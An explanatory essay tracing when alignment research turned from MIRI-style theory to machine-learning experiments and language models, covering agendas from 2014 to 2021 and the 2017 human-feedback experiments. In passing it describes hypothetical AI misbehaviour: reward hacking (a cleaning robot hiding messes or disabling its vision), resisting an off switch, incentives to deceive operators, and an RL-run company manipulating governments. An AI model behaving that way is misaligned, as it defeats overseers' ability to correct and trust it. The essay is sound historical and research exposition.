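# When alignment research turned from theory to machine learning: deep reinforcement learning (2016–2017), GPT-3 (2020) or ChatGPT (2022)

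## Two changes in alignment research and the dates proposed for them

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Around 2014 the field was small, and most of its researchers wrote mathematics and philosophy about idealised agents. By the mid-2020s most alignment researchers ran experiments on large language models, the kind of system behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Some accounts date this change to 2016 and 2017, when researchers began studying the problem in deep reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. Others date it to 2020, when the language model GPT-3 appeared, or to late 2022, when ChatGPT was released to the public.

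Some of that disagreement is about what happened, but a good deal of it comes from loose wording. People use "the turn" in alignment research for two separate changes, and the question "when?" has at least three reasonable meanings.

### Theory-first work in 2014

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the history of thought about catastrophic AI into three eras. The first, an era of speculation, lasted until about 2000. In the second, writers applied decision theory and probability to hypothetical rational agents. The modern era began shortly after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The paper describes the work before that year as largely theoretical. Much of it was theory-first alignment research, which seeks a mathematical account of agents before experimenting on real systems.

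The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 under another name, set out the programme most fully. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), a blog post of 23 December, announced the agenda. In the document itself, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. They broke these questions into six topics:

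- realistic world models: how an agent can learn about a universe that contains the agent
- decision theory: what makes one action the best available
- logical uncertainty: how to reason when one has all the rules but no time to work out everything that follows from them
- Vingean reflection: how to reason about agents smarter than oneself
- error tolerance: how to design an agent that has no incentive to resist correction
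- value learning: how an agent could learn what people want from examples.

This programme is usually called agent foundations, after the title of the document's revised version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014).

Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before experiments because they thought tests alone could not justify enough confidence in a very capable system. They gave an example from hardware research, in which a search program meant to evolve an oscillator circuit instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They expected a more capable system to find stranger shortcuts, some of which might appear only after testing had ended. So they wanted a formal explanation of why the system should work, in addition to evidence that it had worked.

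Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model for such an explanation. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No machine can run that search, but the description gave programmers a standard for their practical shortcuts to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for general intelligence. In the first version of their paper they called it crucial, where lives are at risk, "that the theory come first". In the revised version they made the weaker claim that "certain theoretical insights" should come first. Neither version rules out experiment, and in both, explaining why a practical system solves the abstract problem has to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist.

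One problem from the agenda shows what the daily work was like. Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of logic T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a smarter successor, which will also act only on proofs in T. The parent cannot work through everything the successor will ever do, since if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It has to argue in general terms:

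1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The parent reasons inside T, so step 2 requires T to prove that T is trustworthy. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. A system that proved all its own theorems true would also prove that it never proves a contradiction, and no consistent system of this strength can do that. Löb's theorem gives a more specific limit. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". If T proves □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true"), then T already proves φ. T can therefore prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only when it can prove the statement anyway, and a system that could do this for every statement would prove every statement, including false ones. The parent could still trust a successor with a weaker logic than its own, but that successor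 would need to choose a weaker logic again for the next one. Standards of proof would then fall as the machines became smarter, which is the opposite of the goal.

Soares and Fallenstein listed this among their open technical problems as the Löbian obstacle, a name that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already used in 2013. *Tiling agents*, an entry on the community forum LessWrong, gives the problem's broader name. An agent "tiles" when it makes similar or better versions of itself, which in turn make further versions. The problem is how the original agent can trust that its goals will survive. MIRI's *New report* (15 January 2015) introduced a companion paper by Fallenstein and Soares on Vingean reflection. By then, researchers had partial solutions in toy models and the discouraging finding that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic versions of the logic.

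There was hardly anything to run on a computer. Soares and Fallenstein did cite one working program, by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, in which players read each other's source code and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma based on what they can prove about their opponent. But the program demonstrates a theorem and nothing in it learns, so it is not a machine-learning experiment.

Soares and Fallenstein also used the word "aligned" more narrowly than most people do now. They reserved it for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. A chatbot that follows instructions would not have met this 2014 definition, so the definition leaves out some of what was later called alignment research.

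### Deep reinforcement learning, language models and prosaic alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training means adjusting them until the output scores better on some measure. In reinforcement learning (RL), the measure is a reward. A program, again called an agent, tries actions in a game or simulated world and increasingly chooses those that earned it reward. Deep RL does this with a neural network of many layers. Burden et al. date the boom in neural networks to 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up an old idea, and they list human-level play on most Atari video games and victory over a Go champion among the results.

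The agent pursues the reward its designers wrote down, even when that differs from what they intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this alignment problem with a machine that somebody could build, a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so switches off its own vision.

One remedy is to learn the reward from people. Human judges compare two samples of behaviour and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent then trains by RL against the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots.

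A language model is a neural network first trained, without any reward, to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on one task, or prompt it, which means describing the task in the input, perhaps with a few examples, and letting the model continue the text. Burden et al. single out GPT-3 as the case where prompting made one model competent at many tasks, from adding numbers to writing essays. RLHF also works on language models, with judges comparing two pieces of writing instead of two clips of a game.

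Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the 2017 work, coined the term "prosaic alignment" in 2016 for aligning AI built with known machine-learning methods and without new insight into the nature of intelligence. The term describes a bet about how advanced AI will be built, not a research method, so prosaic alignment work can be purely theoretical.

### The turn to experiment and the turn to language models

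The turn to experiment is the change from theory-first work to experiments on machine-learning systems. The turn to language models is a later change within experimental work, from game-playing and simulated agents to models of text. For some years, many researchers ran experiments without using language models. Burden et al. describe several test-beds from this period. AI Safety Gridworlds consists of tiny simulated worlds that test agents for faults such as reward gaming. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, an agent must cross a three-dimensional space while avoiding hazards, and neither test-bed contains text. Early research on interpretability (the attempt to see how a network computes its answers) studied image networks and found units that detect curves and dogs' heads.

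At least one well-placed researcher, Christiano, had made both changes about a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a MIRI technical report on logic and probability in 2014, then co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and the Atari and robot experiments in 2017. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast that December, mentions that he had gone on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. One career is weak evidence about a field, and Christiano was usually early.

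Someone who came to alignment from mainstream machine learning may remember a single, late change. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir posted on LessWrong, attributes the AI field's eventual interest in alignment to the practical usefulness of alignment methods for large language models. This account fits the turn to language models well, but it concerns outsiders' interest and is little evidence of when existing alignment researchers moved from proving theorems to training agents.

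### Three meanings of "when"

Even when the two changes are treated separately, a date for either can mean different things. The first-appearance date is when someone first did the new kind of work or called for it. The majority date is when the new kind became more than half of the total, by a stated count. The no-return date is when the older kind stopped seriously competing for researchers and funding.

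The dates of the two changes can be far apart. For example, a field might study river floods first only with equations and later with scale models in water tanks.

| Year | Equation papers | Tank papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 7 | 5 | 40 |

Suppose also that in year 7 the last large funder of equation work closes its programme, and new students stop applying to do it. The first-appearance date is year 2. The majority date is year 5, when tank papers are 18 of 33. The no-return date is year 7, although five equation papers still come out that year. Historians could correctly choose any of these dates from the same table, depending on which definition they used.

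The date when tank work becomes the majority also depends on whether one counts papers or people. If a tank paper takes three people and an equation paper one, tank workers already outnumber equation workers by 30 to 16 in year 4, a year before tank papers outnumber equation papers. Equation work shrinks only slowly, from 20 papers to 14 by year 6, and loses its majority because tank work grows. A claim that a field "abandoned" its old methods could therefore mean that the old work shrank or that other work grew.

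First-appearance dates also have a weakness, because almost everything has precedents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew on a large existing literature, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a critical follow-up, puts at 170 surveyed papers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) cites work from 2009 on learning from human feedback and from 2012 on learning from human preferences, well before the famous 2017 experiments. Few of those earlier researchers thought of themselves as working on alignment. The turn to experiment therefore has to be dated from the first such work that people presented as alignment or AI safety research, which leaves some room for judgement.

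No-return dates are the hardest to establish because they depend on budgets and on what people would otherwise have done. In March 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were still working on the successor problem. Their paper *Understanding Trust* (2025) sketched basic results for agents that maximise expected utility and so do not need to prove that each action is safe. This shows that theory-first work had not ended by then, but it does not settle the no-return date, because such work could have continued for years after it stopped competing for most of the field's recruits.

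### The candidates

Various accounts name five events as possible turning points. Many leave out the 2019 event, when OpenAI researchers first used human feedback to train GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3.

| Date | Event | Kind of event | Change it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Research agenda | Turn to experiment |
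| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues train deep RL agents from human preferences | Experiment | Turn to experiment |
| September 2019 | OpenAI researchers train GPT-2 with human feedback | Experiment | Turn to language models |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | New model | Turn to language models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public product | Turn to language models |

The events of 2016, 2017 and 2019 were pieces of alignment research, while GPT-3 and ChatGPT were outside developments that affected the field, even though ChatGPT's training included human feedback. The dates 2020 and 2022 therefore mark likely causes of the change, and anyone who proposes one of them still has to show how quickly the research followed.

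A change in 2022 would have been abrupt and set off by a commercial product. If the change instead began in 2016 and spread over the following years, researchers had largely argued and experimented their way into it before chatbots drew wide public attention. Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared achievements that a scientific community takes as models of which problems and methods count. The date determines whether the field changed paradigms in this sense or whether a small theoretical field kept going while a much larger experimental one grew beside it.

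## What the research agendas said, 2014 to 2021

A research agenda lists the problems that researchers think they and others should work on. Agendas are useful for dating the two changes because each has a date and most specify the kind of system to study. However, they record intentions, which researchers do not always carry out. MIRI, for example, published a theoretical agenda in 2014 and a machine-learning agenda in 2016, but by the end of 2017 the researchers on the machine-learning agenda had moved to other projects.

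### Open problems in mathematics, 2014

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked readers to solve open problems in mathematics and philosophy. One was ontology identification, the problem of finding the things a goal mentions inside an unfamiliar description of the world. For example, a designer might score a machine by the amount of diamond in its surroundings after it has acted, and define diamond by its atomic structure. If the machine's model of the world describes quantum physics, it may contain nothing labelled "atom", and somebody has to work out which parts of the model the goal refers to. A solution would have been a general method for doing this.

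The other example is a machine with an off switch. Researchers had to find preferences that make the machine shut down when someone presses the switch, without giving it a reason to press the switch itself or keep people away from it. A solution to either problem would be a definition and a proof, and would not require training anything.

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that people could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, and that bore specifically on aligned systems. They left out work that humans could safely hand over to machines. This included computer vision and natural language processing, because an intelligent agent would have its own reasons to improve its sight and command of language. They were thinking of language as a skill, not of language models as systems that might need aligning. Still, most alignment researchers later worked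 on language models, and the 2014 agenda mentions language only as an example of what could be left out.

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein stayed away from real systems because nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human machine, and without one they thought it "difficult if not impossible" to begin aligning it. The agenda discusses machine learning mostly as a source of trouble. For example, a system trained on labelled examples of happy humans may conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build simple animated dolls. To avoid this, the system would need to notice what its examples leave open and ask its operators. Soares and Fallenstein remarked that this difficulty is not unique to learning human values, and it was one of the few items in the agenda that a machine-learning researcher would have recognised as ordinary work.

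In a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post, one early reader questioned putting theory before experiment, doubting that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. The reader expected safety and capability to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. One comment doesn't show how many people agreed, but the case for experiment was available to MIRI's readers from the start.

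### Two machine-learning agendas, 2016

On 4 May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a new programme, on which half of its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time for at least a year. MIRI's general agenda left open whether advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the day. The new programme was about the narrower case in which techniques of roughly the kind used in 2016 succeed in producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason as well as people can across most subjects.

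The full agenda followed that summer. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight problems:

- ambiguity: a classifier should notice when its training examples do not settle how to classify a new case
- human imitation: a system should copy what a trusted person would do on a complex task
- informed oversight: a system should help its human overseer to judge its work
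- environmental goals: a system told to put a sandwich in the room should not be content with fooling the camera
- conservative concepts: a system that has seen a hundred burritos should make normal ones, and avoid odd cases such as a tiny burrito
- impact: a system should finish its task with few side effects
- mild optimisation: a system should stop when it has done the job well enough
- instrumental incentives: a system should have no default reason to gather resources or to deceive its operators.

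Most of this was still theory, as the treatment of ambiguity shows. Taylor and colleagues retold an old parable about an army classifier that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to detect the weather, because all the Soviet tanks in its photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. In one existing remedy, "knows what it knows" learning, the program keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, here "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness", and labels a new picture only if they all agree. These two disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the program outputs a special symbol for "don't know" and waits for a human to supply the label, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. Under certain conditions, the program asks only a limited number of questions and never makes a serious mistake.

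Researchers knew efficient versions only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is right. Neural networks met neither condition. Taylor and colleagues wanted to extend the guarantee to neural networks, and said they had in mind promises as strong as "zero significant mistakes" after some initial period. A machine-learning engineer in 2016 would have found that standard unusual.

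The passage on imitation is the closest any of these early agendas came to the later work on language models. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system A that is trained on many of one person's answers, then receives a question in ordinary language and must answer as that person would. They suggested pairing it with a system B that tries to tell A's answers from the human's, so that A learns to fool B. If B could judge grammar but not content, A would learn only to write grammatical sentences. System A looks much like a chatbot trained on human demonstrations. But Taylor and colleagues wanted to know which statistical guarantee could show that A's answers would eventually be good, and they reported no experiment.

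*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June, between MIRI's announcement and its full agenda. Its authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and attached proposed experiments to each. They thought it possible to discuss accidents usefully without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They illustrated five problems with their office-cleaning robot:

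- side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room
- reward hacking: the robot covers a mess with something it cannot see through, or hides so that nobody can tell it about new messes
- scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can only occasionally ask whether somebody has lost something
- safe exploration: the robot may try out mopping techniques, but must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket
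- distributional shift: the robot takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong goal. Scalable oversight matters when the designer can recognise the right behaviour but can't practically check it often. Safe exploration and distributional shift can be problems even with a perfect goal. In the first, the robot has to learn by trying things, and in the second, it has learned in a different setting from the one it works in.

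The problem of side effects appears in all three agendas, so they can be compared on it. Soares and Fallenstein had called it domesticity, and asked how one could tell a machine to leave the physical world alone when its own memory is part of that world. Amodei and colleagues considered candidate formulas, the simplest of which penalises the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the room and its state at the start. An agent trained this way would resist every change, including those other people make. A better formula compares the present course with what would have happened if the agent had stood still, but standing still can be dangerous if the agent is carrying a heavy box.

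Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising "empowerment", the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next. An agent that can only press or not press a button has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. They acknowledged that none of these formulas worked in general. Researchers were still asking the same question as in 2014, but they had changed what they would accept as work on it. A student could write any of the new formulas into a simulated room and watch what happened, which was hardly possible with the 2014 version.

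To keep the discussion concrete, Amodei and colleagues considered only RL agents and systems that learn from labelled examples. They expected safety to matter more because RL was promising, environments were becoming more complicated, and systems were becoming more autonomous. In their view, systems that only output recommendations to people, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential to cause harm. In 2016 they would presumably have put a program that only produced text in the same group.

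The two agendas of 2016 drew partly on the same conversations, so they are not fully separate signs of a change that year. In its May announcement, MIRI thanked Olah, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, for discussions, and credited Christiano with some of the initial ideas. Taylor and colleagues noted a fair amount of overlap between the two agendas, described *Concrete Problems* as more concrete, and called their own topics broader and less explored.

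### What became of MIRI's machine-learning programme

MIRI took up machine learning partly as a hedge. A commenter on *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that the new agenda assumed a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which AGI would arrive soon and be not much more principled than deep learning. In August 2016, MIRI expected "modest progress" from the five people working on the new agenda, but found it hard to say whether there would be breakthroughs because the programme was so new (MIRI 2016). Six others were to continue with the older theoretical problems, where MIRI hoped for advances as important as those of 2015.

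MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) scores the institute's research results from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). Most of the machine-learning work fell under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. MIRI had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, but gave them 1 and 2. Two theoretical topics, logical uncertainty and naturalised induction, together earned a 5. For 2017 MIRI predicted a 1 for both machine-learning headings. MIRI was marking its own work, and each score depends on the single largest result in that area, so the scores are a poor measure of effort. They do suggest that the machine-learning programme was in difficulty before anyone left it.

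By then Taylor was working with two other researchers on a different question, whether certain idealised methods of prediction produce misaligned subagents. Outsiders would have had little reason to notice, because *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk MIRI put online that February, still described the machine-learning problems as current work. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported the departure of LaVictoire and Taylor, the arrival of four full-time researchers, and that research priorities had shifted somewhat.

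MIRI gave a fuller explanation late in 2018, in its *2017 in review* (2018). It had reduced its focus on the machine-learning agenda, which it still considered highly important but had found "less obviously tractable" than its other work. The researchers had left amicably, and their departure caused the largest gap between planned and actual spending in 2017. The review also reports progress under new headings, which do not include error tolerance or value specification. But an expanded version of the 2014 agenda remained a major focus, according to MIRI's *2018 update* (2018).

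In the spring of 2017, MIRI's staff put more weight than before on AGI arriving before 2035 and on its sharing features with existing systems. They cited AlphaGo, the program that had beaten top Go players, as evidence that known techniques could go further than expected without new concepts. MIRI began exploratory research that it did not publish and looked for software engineers to prototype and test safety ideas related to machine learning. The *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* described a stronger push to try out ideas in working code.

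A historian using only MIRI's agendas would date its move to machine learning to the summer of 2016, when the programme was about to stall, and would miss the programming work of 2017, which had no public agenda. *Concrete Problems* is better evidence of practice. Christiano, who co-wrote it, was training agents from human preferences within a year. MIRI responded to the paper by spending less time on general outreach to AI researchers and more on building collaborations with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

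### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment, November 2016

Christiano, who according to Filan finished a doctorate in learning theory only in 2017, set out the argument for prosaic alignment on 19 November 2016. It begins from a conditional very like MIRI's in May, and asks what follows if people can build AGI without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called such a system prosaic AGI. The argument goes roughly like this:

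1. Prosaic AGI is possible. Christiano put the chance that people would build it above 10 per cent, and thought it higher if AGI came soon.
2. Such a system would most likely learn by RL. RL can make a system pursue a reward that somebody knows how to calculate, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system pursue what people actually want.
3. Building the system would not teach its builders how to align it. It involves no new insight into intelligence, by definition, and the engineering details that they would learn on the way matter little to existing alignment proposals.
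4. Researchers can therefore attack the problem almost as well today as they could with the finished system in front of them. Since the work may take a long time, they should start.

Christiano was answering two groups. Some people thought researchers could deal with the problem when it arose. In step 3, he replied that they would know little more by then. Others thought no meaningful work was possible until somebody knew what powerful AI would look like. He replied that we may already know, and that if researchers can do nothing useful now, they will probably be just as stuck when the system exists. Soares and Fallenstein had come close to this second position in 2014, when they gave the lack of working designs as a reason for studying foundations.

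He also calculated an upper limit on how much waiting could help. In the worst case for his argument, every possible design needs a completely different solution. Let p be the probability of the most likely design. A researcher who bets everything on that design does useful work with probability p, while one who knew the design in advance would certainly do useful work. Advance knowledge therefore multiplies expected output by at most 1/p. If the most likely design has a one in four chance, knowing the design multiplies expected output by at most four, which is a real gain but hardly a reason to do nothing in the meantime.

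To show why failure would matter, Christiano described a company that an RL system runs for profit. The system might make widgets more cheaply than human competitors, and might also manipulate governments or extort money. Shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and its reward signal. Developers could agree to use only restricted versions, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. He expected such an agreement to be fragile, though he thought people would probably muddle through.

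Researchers at MIRI objected that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought the best hope was to understand intelligence much more deeply before building it, and that anyone who reached AGI without that understanding would be in serious trouble. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the argument must rule out every possible solution, and that nobody had an argument close to that standard. He added that if the objection were right, people would badly need to know, because they could not catch up on alignment later and would have to coordinate to avoid building such systems at all.

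Neither side had much evidence, and part of the disagreement was about what success means. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary by the AI research group AI Impacts, describes MIRI's aim as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. Neural networks will naturally seem less promising to a researcher who needs a guarantee. Christiano also thought alignment was reasonably likely to be easy, partly because many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible.

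In 2016 Christiano called for work on a new subject, work that would be largely theoretical at first. He wrote that the approaches he had considered were not "shovel-ready" and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. His argument is therefore good evidence that a leading researcher wanted the field to think about trained networks by late 2016, but weaker evidence of the turn to experiment.

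### Reward modelling, 2018

In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, proposed an approach that researchers were already trying out in prototypes. Their paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described this direction in terms of deep RL and cited a growing body of work in which neural networks learned from feedback, including the 2017 experiments on human preferences.

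Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave as the user intends. At each step an agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on all its past actions and observations, and a policy solves the alignment problem if the resulting behaviour is what the user intended. As in the 2017 experiments, the agent trains against a reward model. The user only has to judge outcomes, and the agent has to work out which of its many actions led to the good ones.

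They stated two assumptions:

- People's intentions can be learned accurately enough from data. Most humans manage it, and machine learning had already coped with fuzzy ideas such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.
- For many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train agents to do things that they could not do themselves.

Leike and colleagues gave a counterexample to their second assumption, that judging an answer is easier than finding it. With a yes-or-no question, judging is as hard as finding. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than inventing one. For tasks too complex for a person to judge alone, they proposed recursion, in which agents that people have already trained help them evaluate the next agent. Recursion was a proposed procedure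 for the informed oversight problem of 2016.

The paper also argues briefly that a suitable reward always exists, provided the agent behaves as intended in at least one possible course of events. A designer could then in principle define a reward that the agent earns in full only when it behaves as intended, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would behave well. The argument does not show how to find this reward, and real agents do not maximise perfectly, so the approach depends in practice on the assumption that people can teach intentions through feedback. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this and warned readers not to treat their research direction as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

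Taylor and colleagues at MIRI had asked for systems that eventually make no significant mistakes. Leike and colleagues set a lower standard. They thought complete trust was impossible and unnecessary, and aimed for a "minimal viable product", with enough evidence to say that new systems were more aligned than current ones. Researchers can measure progress towards that goal by experiment, but could hardly do so if the goal were perfection.

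The introduction to "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) anticipated agents that answer emails and write software, but the methods the paper discussed were for deep RL, and the familiar test-beds were games. The paper treated RL as general enough to cover nearly every valuable task that a person can do on a computer, so it did not need to single out language models.

### Existing large models, 2021

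The systems recommended for alignment research had changed by March 2021, when Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that researchers should practise on large models that already existed. A model like GPT-3 has absorbed a great deal of medical writing and may in some sense know more about illness than most of its users. But it was trained to continue text, so it won't necessarily give the best advice it can. Cotra proposed trying to draw out that advice using feedback from people who know less than the model does.

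Her method for testing this is nicknamed "sandwiching" because the model's knowledge lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Ordinary people try to train the model to give good answers, using whatever tools and procedures researchers can devise. Experts take no part in the training but check the results at the end. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues had worried about an overseer who could not tell whether a machine had plagiarised its story. With sandwiching, researchers could study that kind of problem on a real system and find out whether they had solved it. The method does not reproduce the hardest case, in which no human expert exists to check the results.

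In December 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff had founded that year, published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their target was a text assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. They argued that researchers could no longer put off working directly on alignment for lack of capable systems, because language models could now attempt almost any task that people could put into words. Amodei and Olah were among the co-authors, five years after they had placed speech systems among the less dangerous kinds of AI. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) used a large pretrained model with human-feedback training as their working picture of how AGI would be built.

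| Date | Agenda | System to study | Work it called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | Idealised reasoning agents | Definitions and proofs |
| May to July 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | Future systems that resemble current machine learning | Mostly theory |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | RL agents and systems that learn from labelled examples | Experiments |
| November 2016 | Christiano | Prosaic AGI, probably trained by RL | Methods first, then experiments |
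| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Deep RL agents with a learned reward | Experiments |
| March 2021 | Cotra | Existing large models such as GPT-3 | Experiments |
| December 2021 | Askell and colleagues | A general text assistant | Experiments |

On this evidence, the first clear call for experiments came in June 2016, and language models replaced deep RL agents as the recommended system sometime between 2018 and March 2021. GPT-3 came out in that period, and Cotra's argument relies on it. Her post appeared twenty months before ChatGPT, and the paper by Askell and colleagues eleven months before, so ChatGPT cannot have first led researchers to recommend language models.

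However, OpenAI researchers had trained GPT-2 with human feedback in September 2019, a year and a half before Cotra wrote. In this case the experiments came before the agendas, whereas MIRI set out an agenda in 2016 and most of the work it proposed was never done. The seven documents are also a small and probably biased sample, since later writers tend to remember the agendas that people followed.

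## The human-feedback experiments, from Atari to InstructGPT

Two years before the GPT-2 experiment of September 2019, some of the same researchers had used the same method, RLHF, on Atari games and simulated robots. They and their colleagues used it again in 2020 to train models that summarise text, and in 2022 to produce InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. If alignment research on language models was a new line of work, the method, the people or the reasons they gave should have changed somewhere in this series. The results are too old to be a guide to current systems, but they help to date the two changes.

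### Comparing clips, 2017

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily specify or demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, which is hard to reward with a formula. They linked this problem to worries about misalignment, citing Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. When it announced the work, DeepMind (2017) warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

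In principle a person could score everything an agent does, but deep RL agents practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. With a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed far fewer human judgements. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its game or simulation, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. The software takes pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they cannot compare the two, in which case the software discards the pair.
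3. The software adjusts the reward model to agree better with the choices that people have made so far.

The reward model takes one step of behaviour, meaning what the agent observed and what it did, and outputs a number. Let R(A) be the sum of these numbers over all the steps in clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

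Chess players will know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. The reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when its predictions fit the human choices badly. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −[μ(A) × ln P(A over B) + μ(B) × ln P(B over A)]

If the person chose clip A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both values are 1/2. The total loss is the sum of the losses from all comparisons.

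In a simplified example from the table-tennis game Pong, the agent returns the ball in clip A and misses it in clip B. Each clip has three steps, though the real Atari clips had 25. The reward model gives the steps of clip A 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so R(A) is 1.5, and gives those of clip B 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so R(B) is 0.5. Then P(A over B) is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 0.73. If the person picks clip A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks clip B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes R(B) up and R(A) down. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, and the researchers had to fix the scale of the reward themselves.

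Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. In the example, this only lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71, but it matters more when the prediction is close to 0 or 1. If R(A) exceeded R(B) by 10 and a judge pressed the wrong key, the loss without the allowance would be about 10, and training would change the model a lot because of one mistake. With the allowance, the loss cannot exceed about 3.

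They also trained several reward models, averaged their outputs, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

Contractors did most of the judging for the standard tasks, taking three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary RL with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. Agents came close to ordinary RL on some games and beat it on the racing game Enduro, because judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the agent trained on feedback from real people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between them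 mean little.

People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. For an Atari game, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 of the 50 million steps of training. At the US minimum wage, the judging cost about $36 per game, against about $25 for computing. The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward, and did the judging themselves. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

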